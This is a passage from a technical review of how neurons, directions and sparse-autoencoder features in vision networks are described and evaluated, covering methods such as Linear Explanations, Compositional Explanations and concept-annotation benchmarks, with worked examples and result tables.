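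|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 25% | 0.69 |
| wheel | 0% | 75% | 0.71 |
| dog or wheel | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |

"Dog" fits all of the top 100 images, so it would pass any test based on them, but it leaves out three quarters of the images that activate the unit. "Wheel" fits none of the top images but has a slightly higher correlation, because there are three times as many wheels and each still activates the unit fairly strongly. A describer that starts from the top images would never produce "wheel". One that searches the whole range for a single concept would choose it, but raters who saw only the top images would reject it.

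Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, show a real neuron of this kind. Neuron 136 in the last block of a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. They found this by dividing the neuron's activation range into eight equal bands and plotting the classes of the images in each band. The describers they compared missed the dogs. Neuron 140 in the same layer responds to different types of bird at different strengths, so "bird" would cover most of its range. A unit therefore doesn't always have a second, unrelated role when its lower-ranked images show a different subject.

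### How much the weaker activations matter

Leaving out the weaker activations would do little harm if they hardly affected the network's answers. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of the ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability, on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They combined the two changes into one effect per image, then calculated how much of a channel's total effect, ignoring signs, came from its top images.

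| Images, ranked by activation | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2 per cent | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10 per cent | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50 per cent | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 15 images matters eight or nine times as much as an average image, but together they make up only 0.03% of the 50,000 images. MILAN uses only these 15, and CLIP-Dissect uses only the top 100 by default.

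The figures probably exaggerate how much a description of the top images misses. Zero ablation removes a channel's usual background level, which can slightly change the loss on any image. The total adds up the absolute changes over tens of thousands of images, so these small changes could make up a large part of it. Repeating the measurement with mean ablation would show how much they contribute.

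### Formulas, bands and weighted sums

Researchers have tried several ways to describe more than one concept per unit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single labels to logical formulas. They applied their method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies places, with a vocabulary of 1,105 labelled concepts:

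1. Score each concept against the channel's top 0.5 per cent of positions, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these to further concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT, and keep the ten best formulas.
3. Repeat the previous step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields raises the IoU to 0.17, so the unit seems to detect sports fields in general. Across all channels, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining mismatch may come from noisy activations, errors by the neurons or concepts missing from the vocabulary.

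The formulas describe only the strongest activations, because the method discards everything below the cut-off before the search begins. If the dog-and-wheel unit counts as active on only its top 1 per cent of images, "dog" has an IoU of 1 and "dog or wheel" has an IoU of 0.25, so the search would rank "dog" higher even though it is the less complete description.

INVERT can also join its class labels into logical formulas, and Oikarinen and colleagues explain that it chooses the formula with the highest AUC. This avoids a cut-off, but the formula can still leave out something the unit responds to. Every dog image activates the example unit more than any image without a dog, so "dog" already has a perfect AUC of 1, and adding "or wheel" can't improve it.

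Clustered Compositional Explanations, a 2023 method, addresses the cut-off by dividing a unit's activation range into five bands and searching for a separate formula in each. For the example unit, it could return "dog" for the highest band and "wheel" for a middle one.

In Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng instead cover the whole range with one weighted sum. Write P(c | x) for the probability that image x contains concept c. A description with concepts c₁ to cₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ then predicts the activation

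s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + … + wₖP(cₖ | x).

For the example unit, 1 × dog + 0.6 × wheel predicts every activation exactly. The method first fits weights for the whole vocabulary, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a short description one concept at a time, each time testing the ten unused concepts with the largest weights. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation by more than 0.02.

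The method uses 70 per cent of the probe images for fitting, 10 per cent for deciding when to stop and 20 per cent for the final score. Longer descriptions need this separation, because allowing more concepts can only improve the fit to the images used in the search.

Neither logical formulas nor weighted sums suit every unit. The formula "dog OR wheel" doesn't show that a unit responds at 1.0 to one and 0.6 to the other. A weighted sum can't express a condition, such as when MILAN's neuron responds to grass only if animals are nearby. A sum of "grass" and "animal" would wrongly predict some activation for an empty lawn, while the formula "grass AND animal" would predict none.

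### Scores for one concept and for several

The SigLIP-based scoring of eight describers used descriptions with only one concept each. The same researchers also scored longer descriptions of neurons in the same two layers. The table gives average correlations, with the number of concepts in brackets. Compositional Explanations appears beside Network Dissection, the single-label method it extends.

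| Describer | ResNet-50, one concept | ResNet-50, several | ViT-B/16, one concept | ViT-B/16, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.241 | 0.377 (4.7) | 0.297 | 0.349 (1.8) |
| Linear Explanations, class labels | 0.179 | 0.292 (4.4) | 0.270 | 0.324 (2.0) |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.234 (3) | 0.134 | 0.110 (3) |
| Network Dissection / Compositional Explanations | 0.124 | 0.140 (3) | 0.034 | 0.047 (3) |
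| Clustered Compositional Explanations | – | 0.151 (15) | – | 0.057 (15) |

With SigLIP labels, the extra concepts raised the correlation of Linear Explanations by more than half on ResNet-50. Squaring the average correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in activation the descriptions account for, and this rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. On the transformer it rose less, from about 9 to 12 per cent, and the descriptions were much shorter. Oikarinen and Weng think they were shorter because the transformer's neurons tend either to have one clear meaning or to be very hard to interpret, and both cases produce short descriptions.

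A longer description can score lower than a shorter one. Clustered Compositional Explanations scored lower with 15 concepts than Linear Explanations did with one, on both networks. INVERT's score on the transformer fell when it could use three concepts. The added concepts may have excluded images that activate the neuron, because INVERT maximises AUC, which barely penalises a description for being too narrow.

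Linear Explanations also benefits from the choice of test, because it fits its weights to the activations and uses correlation to decide when to stop, while the logical methods optimise other scores. Its labels and scores come from related SigLIP models, much as in the human study. When Oikarinen and Weng scored the ResNet-50 descriptions with an older CLIP model instead, its score fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.187 to 0.173. So the related models account for some of the lead, but not most of it. The version of Linear Explanations that learns from class labels, without SigLIP, still scored 0.255.

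They also tested whether the descriptions preserve what the rest of the network needs from a neuron. They replaced the neuron's activation on each image with the value that the description predicts, and measured how much the loss changed. Their score compares this with replacing every activation by the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (total loss change with predictions) / (total loss change with the average).

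A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no more useful than the neuron's average activation scores 0. On the last block of the ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.073, CLIP-Dissect 0.022 and MILAN 0.014. Even Linear Explanations, with nearly five concepts per description, therefore removed only about 7 per cent of the disturbance caused by replacing the neuron with a constant. Oikarinen and Weng attribute much of the shortfall to neurons that have no simple description, although they say better descriptions and a better scoring model would also help.

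### What a longer description costs the reader

The ten-concept formula for unit 106 is more accurate than "bullring", but a person would say "sports fields, except football". The formula is long because the vocabulary has no entry for sports fields. Similarly, Mu and Andreas report the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a unit that detects vertical rails, which the vocabulary also lacks. The number of concepts in a formula is therefore a poor guide to how many things a unit responds to.

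It can be hard to tell which of these problems a long description has. For one ResNet-50 neuron, Network Dissection wrote "hand", MILAN "human hands" and CLIP-Dissect "lobster", while Linear Explanations gave

4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument.

Two of these concepts overlap, so the description covers about two separate things. But the neuron may be responding to hands, since people hold both lobsters and flutes. Testing it on pictures of empty hands, and of lobsters and flutes that nobody is holding, would help settle this.

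The weights are also hard to interpret. The two versions of Linear Explanations often pick similar concepts for the same neuron, but the SigLIP version gives them larger weights, probably because its probabilities are on a different scale from the class labels. A reader therefore can't tell from a weight of 4 how strongly a picture of seafood activates the neuron. With Clustered Compositional Explanations, the reader has to combine up to 15 concepts across five bands. Oikarinen and Weng consider such descriptions hard to understand and argue that weighted sums can be about as complete while being far simpler.

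How detailed a description should be depends on its use. Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.355 on the ResNet-50 when the number of concepts was fixed at four, and 0.377 with five. A person browsing thousands of neurons might accept the lower score, but someone deciding which neurons to delete would want to know about every important role. Separate short descriptions, which PRISM uses for language models, may be easier to read than one long formula. Checking a longer description by hand also takes more work, because raters have to label the images for every concept in it.

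### Measuring whether a unit has several meanings

A researcher can also try to measure polysemanticity without relying on any particular description. Mu and Andreas did this by hand for 128 random neurons from the place classifier, examining each one alongside its ten-concept formula. They judged that 40 of them (31 per cent) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Among the other 88, they found 50 with concepts clearly related in meaning, such as types of tower, and 28 with concepts that shared a visual pattern but had no obvious link between the words, like the rails. The remaining 10 detected a restricted version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

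*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* replaces the human judgement with a calculation. As for labelling, a vision model embeds crops of the unit's top images. A clustering program then sorts the embeddings into two groups. If V₁ and V₂ are the sums of the embeddings in each group, the measure is

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(V₁, V₂).

The measure is high when the vision model represents the two groups of images very differently. The program always makes two groups, even when every image shows the same thing, so the measure is an index rather than a count of meanings. For example, a penalty on activations during training lowered a ResNet-34's average from 91.5 to 67.0 per cent, but this doesn't mean 67 per cent of its neurons were polysemantic.

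The researchers compared the index with the judgements of Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker looked at a unit's top 20 image crops and reported whether the crops had one theme, two, three or more, or none. Some control questions mixed the images of two neurons with clear meanings. Excluding people who did badly on the controls left 85 of 108 sets of answers. The correlation between the index and the remaining judgements was above 0.74.

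The workers and the index both relied on top images, so this check can't show whether either would detect a meaning that appears only at lower activations. For example, the top 20 images of the dog-and-wheel unit all show dogs. Workers would report one theme and the index would probably be low, so neither would reveal that the unit also responds to wheels.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a language model as the judge to study how polysemanticity changes as models grow. They compared ordinary neurons with "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in independently trained models. To find the Rosetta neurons, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in another and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match. They then showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that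 most activated a neuron, out of 50,000 generated images, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all.

Dravid and colleagues found that as vision models in three families got larger, GPT-5.4 judged a greater share of Rosetta neurons to have one meaning, but a smaller share of other neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by about 60 per cent. Most of the added neurons therefore belong to the group that becomes harder to describe with one concept.

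Dravid and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.4, by having it predict activations for ten new images per neuron. Five ranked just below the top 20, and five were random images from the lower half. The judge classified 79 per cent of them correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. It can therefore extract useful information from the top images, but the test skips the middle of the range. For the dog-and-wheel unit, the five activating images would all show dogs, as the top 20 do.

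The share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to have one meaning also fell as the number of top images it saw rose from 2 to 50. The gap between Rosetta neurons and the others stayed about the same, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than either share alone. Both shares depend on how meanings are counted. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. They told GPT-5.4 to count a shared pattern as a single feature even if it was hard to name, so a neuron could be judged to have one meaning without having a good short description.

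### How often a description covers only the top activations

None of these studies counts how many descriptions fit a unit's top images but fail on images that activate it more weakly. To count them, a researcher would need to score each description separately on the two sets of images and define failure in advance. The existing results show only indirectly how common the problem is.

The closest figure is the 31 per cent of neurons that Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic. They sampled 128 neurons, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, before allowing for mistakes in their judgements. They looked for unrelated concepts only in the 0.5 per cent of positions where each neuron was most active, so a neuron with a second role at lower activations could count as having one meaning. If their judgements were right, the share across all activation levels is probably higher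 in that network. But this is not the share of descriptions that leave something out, because MAIA, for instance, can name several concepts for one neuron, and a single label can miss weaker activations even when the neuron has only one broad meaning.

The improvement from 0.241 to 0.377 on the ResNet-50 shows that one concept typically leaves out something that a few more can capture. Some of the gain comes from pairs of related concepts, such as "seafood" and "crustacean", so the missing part isn't always an unrelated concept. Incomplete descriptions could explain the low human-rated correlations and the moderate activation rates on generated images, but labelling errors would also lower both.

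Together, these results suggest that single-concept descriptions are often incomplete for late layers of convolutional classifiers. The results don't support a specific percentage, and the smaller gain on ViT-B/16 suggests that the problem varies between networks.

A correlation can't be converted into a failure rate. An average of 0.24, for example, doesn't mean that about three quarters of the descriptions are wrong, partly because a complete description can have a low correlation. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1 on dogs, which appear in 1 per cent of images, and varies randomly around 0 on all other images with a standard deviation of 0.2. Only dogs activate it strongly, so "dog" is the right description. Its correlation is only 0.45, because the small fluctuations on the other 99 per cent of images together account for most of the variation. "Dog" scored higher, at 0.69, as an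 incomplete description of the dog-and-wheel unit, even though it missed three quarters of the images that activate the unit.

SigLIP's mistakes can also lower a correlation, as can a description that is wrong even for the top images. That is a different failure from a description that is right only for the top images.

An average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. An average correlation of 0.3 could mean that every description scores 0.3, or that three in ten are perfect and the rest are useless. The second pattern is plausible for ViT-B/16. In its last block, Oikarinen and Weng found some neurons with correlations above 0.9, while about 5 per cent hardly activated on any image and so had nothing to describe.

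## Descriptions of directions and sparse-autoencoder features

When a neuron responds to several things, researchers can write a longer description of it or look for a better unit to describe. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a weighted sum of their activations may have a simple description even though no single neuron does. Sparse autoencoders learn such sums automatically, but their training objective doesn't measure whether the results match anything a person would recognise.

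### Two concepts in two neurons

Suppose that stripes in an image add 2 to neuron A's activation and 1 to neuron B's, while water adds 1 to A and 2 to B. If s and w are the strengths of stripes and water, the two activations are

a = 2s + w

b = s + 2w.

Both neurons respond to both concepts, so "stripes" is an incomplete description of A and "water" is an incomplete description of B. But solving the two equations recovers each concept exactly:

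s = (2a − b) / 3

w = (2b − a) / 3.

| Image | a | b | (2a − b) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Water only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum in the last column is a direction in activation space, and "stripes" describes it completely. Stripes raise B's activation, but B has a negative weight because subtracting some of B cancels the response to water. Weighting each neuron by how much stripes excite it (2a + b) would give 5 for stripes and 4 for water, which barely separates the two.

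*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a similar example of a tiny network whose hidden neurons don't individually match its inputs. After a change of axes, the value along the first new axis equals the first input, and the value along the second equals the second input. Most directions are harder to interpret. In the AlexNet experiment by Bau and colleagues, fewer units matched a concept as the random rotations got larger.

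Two neurons can't always keep three concepts apart. If grass adds 1 to each neuron, a picture with grass at strength 3 produces activations of 3 and 3, the same as a picture with stripes and water. Superposition is when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can work well if few of the concepts appear together. Anthropic distinguishes superposition from composition, though people call both kinds of representation distributed. The earlier zebra example is closer to composition because each unit had an accurate description, whereas neurons A and B have no simple one.

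### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Let x be the list of a layer's activations for one image or one patch. A basic sparse autoencoder computes a longer list of features z and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are constants that the autoencoder learns. Each row of W_enc holds the weights that read one feature, like 2/3 and −1/3 for stripes. The matching column of W_dec holds the pattern that the feature adds to the layer, like 2 and 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

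‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_k.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on 100 million patch activations from vision transformers. Each activation had 768 dimensions, and each autoencoder had 24,576 features, or 32 for each dimension.

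Neither term refers to human concepts. Given activations of 3 and 3, an autoencoder that prefers the fewest active features would report grass, even if the picture showed a zebra beside a lake. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three known failures:

- Feature splitting divides one concept among several features. One feature might respond to stripes and another to the belly, while neither alone detects a striped belly.
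- Feature absorption gives a general feature blind spots that specialised features cover. A "bird" feature might stay inactive on flamingos because there is a separate flamingo feature.
- Feature composition merges concepts that often occur together, such as a dog and its leash.

A describer working from top activations could easily miss the second failure, because the top images of the "bird" feature would all show birds, with no sign that flamingos are missing.

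### What people recognise in learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions in three online studies. They recruited 481 people and analysed the responses of the 392 who completed the studies successfully. Each person saw only neurons or only directions, and did 40 trials.

The task was a version of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's. Each participant saw nine strongly activating images on the right and nine contrasting images on the left, then decided which of two further images shared a visual pattern with those on the right. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

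The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. Colin and colleagues preferred this method to sparse autoencoders because it is more stable and suits activations that are never negative. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. These directions mattered to the network's answers at least as much as the neurons did, according to a gradient-based measure.

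| Study | Network | Participants | Correct, neurons | Correct, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50, matched contrast images | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG-16, matched contrast images | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the second study, people answered wrongly 14.9 per cent of the time for directions and 23.8 per cent for neurons, so they made more than a third fewer mistakes with directions. In the first study, people could sometimes answer without finding the pattern, for example by noticing that only the left-hand images showed monkeys. In the later studies, the researchers therefore chose left-hand images from the same or related ImageNet categories. After inspecting the trials, they judged that this had only partly solved the problem.

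In both networks, people recognised directions from deeper layers more easily, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between accuracy and depth, but neurons showed no clear trend. People did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 when judging directions, with no statistically significant difference between the networks when judging neurons. ResNet-50's directions were also spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues describe in the journal version as consistent with "potentially more superposed representations".

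These studies support using directions as units, but they don't test descriptions, because participants never read one. They also cover only strong activations, since the right-hand images came from the 150 that activated a unit most. Each direction came from a single neuron's top images. From the dog-and-cupcake neuron, the method might extract an easily recognised dog direction, while one of the other nine directions represents cupcakes. This is useful for separating the neuron's concepts, but describing the neuron fully would require describing several directions.

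*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a later study by some of the same researchers, used features from sparse autoencoders. Colin, Oliver and Serre showed 228 people a feature's top images, heatmaps of where it was active and a synthetic visualisation. Participants then clicked where they thought the feature was in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, average scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71.0 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, to 86.0 for a ViT-B trained on labelled images.

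People could therefore often find these features in new images. But participants had to locate a feature, not judge whether it was present, so someone with too broad an idea of the feature might still click in the right place. The study also had no neurons for comparison.

### Similarity models in place of participants

Such experiments are too expensive to run on every feature of a large autoencoder. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose replacing the participants with perceptual-similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS, which were trained to imitate human judgements of how alike two images look.

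AutoPsych has two benchmarks based on odd-one-out tasks, which involve picking the image least like the others. One measures whether a unit's top images look consistent. The other measures how diverse a set of units is, as a rough guide to how many concepts the units cover. Without the diversity benchmark, an autoencoder could score well with many near-identical dog features.

The conference abstract gives no results, so the accuracy of these benchmarks remains unknown. The general approach has some support. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues automated the two-panel image task in 2024 using perceptual similarity, and the results correlated strongly with human results.

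Because AutoPsych needs no text, it can assess patterns that have no name but can't show whether a description is right. It also relies on top images, so it would miss a feature's weaker roles.

### Matching features to labelled concepts

Klotz and colleagues compared features with labels people had already given to images. They used CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels such as breast pattern and wing colour, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with labels for objects. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

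They counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero, and scored its match to each label with F1. Because of feature splitting, they also let up to three features represent one label together:

1. Find the feature that best matches the images with the label.
2. Remove the images that this feature covers, and find the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
3. Treat the group as active whenever any of its features is active, and keep the new feature only if this raises F1.

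Suppose 100 images have the label "striped belly". One feature is active on 60 of them and on 10 images without the label, for an F1 of 0.71. A second feature is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 5 other images without the label. Together, the two features cover 90 of the 100 images with 15 false positives, which raises F1 to 0.88.

Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features. The best results usually came from preferring features that were rarely active outside the concept, even if they missed some instances of it. All the autoencoders scored well below simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings held information about the concepts that small groups of features did not capture.

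A larger autoencoder is more likely to have a feature that matches a concept by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also tested whether the matched features respond to the concept itself or to something that usually accompanies it. They used the image editor FLUX.2 to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled respect, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted. In the COCO pairs, they removed one kind of object. A classifier and then a person checked the edits.

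For each pair, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score, TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched group switches on minus the share in which it switches off. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 per cent of pairs and off in 10 per cent, Δ_add is 0.5. If the "solid" group switches off in 40 per cent and never switches on, Δ_rem is −0.4 and the score is 0.9. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove things.

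Autoencoders whose features matched the labels well sometimes responded poorly to the edits. For TopK autoencoders on birds, matches improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, most designs also responded worse to edits at the largest sizes, even though their matches stayed the same or improved. One exception, Matryoshka, which learns nested sets of features, did best at 2,048 features but had lower scores overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. The largest autoencoder they tested had a sixth as many features as those of Stevens and colleagues, so the trend may not continue at the larger scale.

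The edits provide stronger evidence than top images, and the researchers also confirmed that features matched to unchanged attributes stayed stable. But both scores are averages over labelled concepts, not over features, so an autoencoder with a few good features for every label and thousands of meaningless ones could score very well. The results don't show how many features have a good description, and a feature for something nobody labelled can't raise the autoencoder's scores.

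### Predicting activations from a description

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested written descriptions directly. The hypothesis in the title is that networks represent human concepts as roughly perpendicular directions. The researchers adapted a method from language models, in which one model explains a feature and a model then uses the explanation to predict its activations:

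1. Train a sparse autoencoder on patch activations.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 caption every square.
3. Give a language model from the Gemma family the captions and activations for five of a feature's top ten images, and ask it to name the concept.
4. Give the model that description and the captions for ten other images, five from the top and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
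5. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

They ran this on every combination of three kinds of autoencoder, three vision models and three image collections, 27 in all. The table gives results for each kind of autoencoder across its nine combinations. "Vanilla" is the basic design with a penalty. Matching pursuit selects features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.

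| Autoencoder | Features active on a patch | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | about 50% | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, with an R² of at least 0.89, so accurate reconstruction does not ensure that features are easy to describe. When the researchers shuffled the captions for one configuration, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01, which confirms that the predictions depended on what the captions said.

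As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to DINOv2's own dimensions, using bird photographs and a vanilla autoencoder. In the final layer, the average correlation was 0.35 for the autoencoder's features and 0.28 for the original dimensions. The autoencoder's lead was larger in one earlier layer, but most of the original dimensions there had no valid score. In layer 2, 181 dimensions had no valid score because both their true and predicted activations were all zero. The comparison is therefore reasonably complete only in the final layer, and it covers one model and one collection of images.

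The Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's strongly activating images are according to a separate vision model, gave the opposite result. It was higher for the original dimensions in every layer Chiaburu and colleagues tested. Across the 27 combinations, it did not correlate strongly with the scores from the written descriptions. They conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to establish that features are interpretable. But their data come from three autoencoder designs repeated nine times, so the correlations between measures may largely reflect differences among those designs.

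Predicting activations square by square improves on judging whole images. A feature for branches should be active in some squares of a bird photograph and inactive in others, so even the top images contain useful negative examples. However, half the test images still come from the top ten. Of the 12,288 features, the researchers also considered only those that were active often enough, and scored the 200 of these with the highest average activation. This could easily leave out rare features, which are a major reason for using a sparse autoencoder.

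A low score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is hard to describe, because the captions may omit the relevant detail. The human check was also small. Sixteen people explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations. Across 14 images, the correlation between their scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Suppressing a feature

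A researcher can also test what a feature does to the network's output. Stevens and colleagues change one feature and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors don't affect the result. If d_k is the pattern that feature k adds to the layer, their procedure amounts to

x′ = x + (z′_k − z_k) d_k.

In the two-neuron example, suppressing the stripes feature changes the activations for stripes and water from (3, 3) to (1, 2), the same as for water alone. Setting neuron A to zero would instead give (0, 3), which no combination of stripes and water produces.

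Stevens and colleagues applied this to a classifier of bird species built on CLIP. When they suppressed a feature they had labelled "blue feathers", the prediction for a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. They also suppressed a "sand" feature everywhere in a DINOv2 model that labels each part of a scene. The model then labelled the sandy areas "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for the rest of the scene changed little.

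These results fit the labels well, and the changes are more specific than a general loss of accuracy. But they are selected examples, with no success rate or comparison with other equally active features. In one example, suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van, so the label may be too narrow and "vehicle" might be a better description.

Stevens and colleagues also found a DINOv2 feature that was active on images of Brazil, but its top ImageNet images showed lamps. They therefore rejected "Brazil" as its description, which a researcher who had tested only images of Brazil would have accepted.

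*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) intervenes on sparse-autoencoder features to steer the images that Stable Diffusion generates.

### Easier to describe, or only sparser?

Making a unit sparser can raise its description's score without improving anyone's understanding of the network. Subtracting 0.7 from every activation of the earlier dog-and-wheel unit and replacing negative results with zero lowers the activation from 1.0 to 0.3 on dogs and from 0.6 to zero on wheels, so the correlation between "dog" and the activation rises from 0.69 to 1. But this only leaves the response to wheels out of the account, and the original unit still passes that response on to the next layer.

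A sparse autoencoder can apply similar cut-offs through its constants and ReLU. Training it to reduce reconstruction error offers some protection, because leaving out the wheels increases that error. The wheel information may still end up in features that nobody can describe, or in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

There is good evidence that sparsity is not the whole explanation. Klotz and colleagues tested an untrained TopK autoencoder, and its features matched the labels much less well than a trained autoencoder's. Its TAPAScore was also close to zero, even though the TopK rule limits the number of active features with or without training. The Monosemanticity Score barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations, so it is a poor measure of what training adds.

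Directions can also help without a sparsity penalty. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than its neurons. When Chiaburu and colleagues compared autoencoder features with DINOv2's own dimensions, about half of the features were active on each patch, so extreme sparsity can't explain why the features scored higher. Of their three designs, the sparsest scored highest, but the one with intermediate sparsity scored lowest.

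The advantage of directions and features over neurons is less certain for written descriptions than for visual patterns. Colin and colleagues' participants recognised directions more easily than neurons, but they saw only top images and no text. Klotz and colleagues did not compare features with neurons. A direct test would raise each neuron's cut-off until the neuron was active on as many images as a given feature, then correlate descriptions of both with their activations over the whole probe set. Because raising the cut-offs discards information, the test would also need to measure how much of the layer's activity the described neurons could reproduce together, and do the same for the described features.
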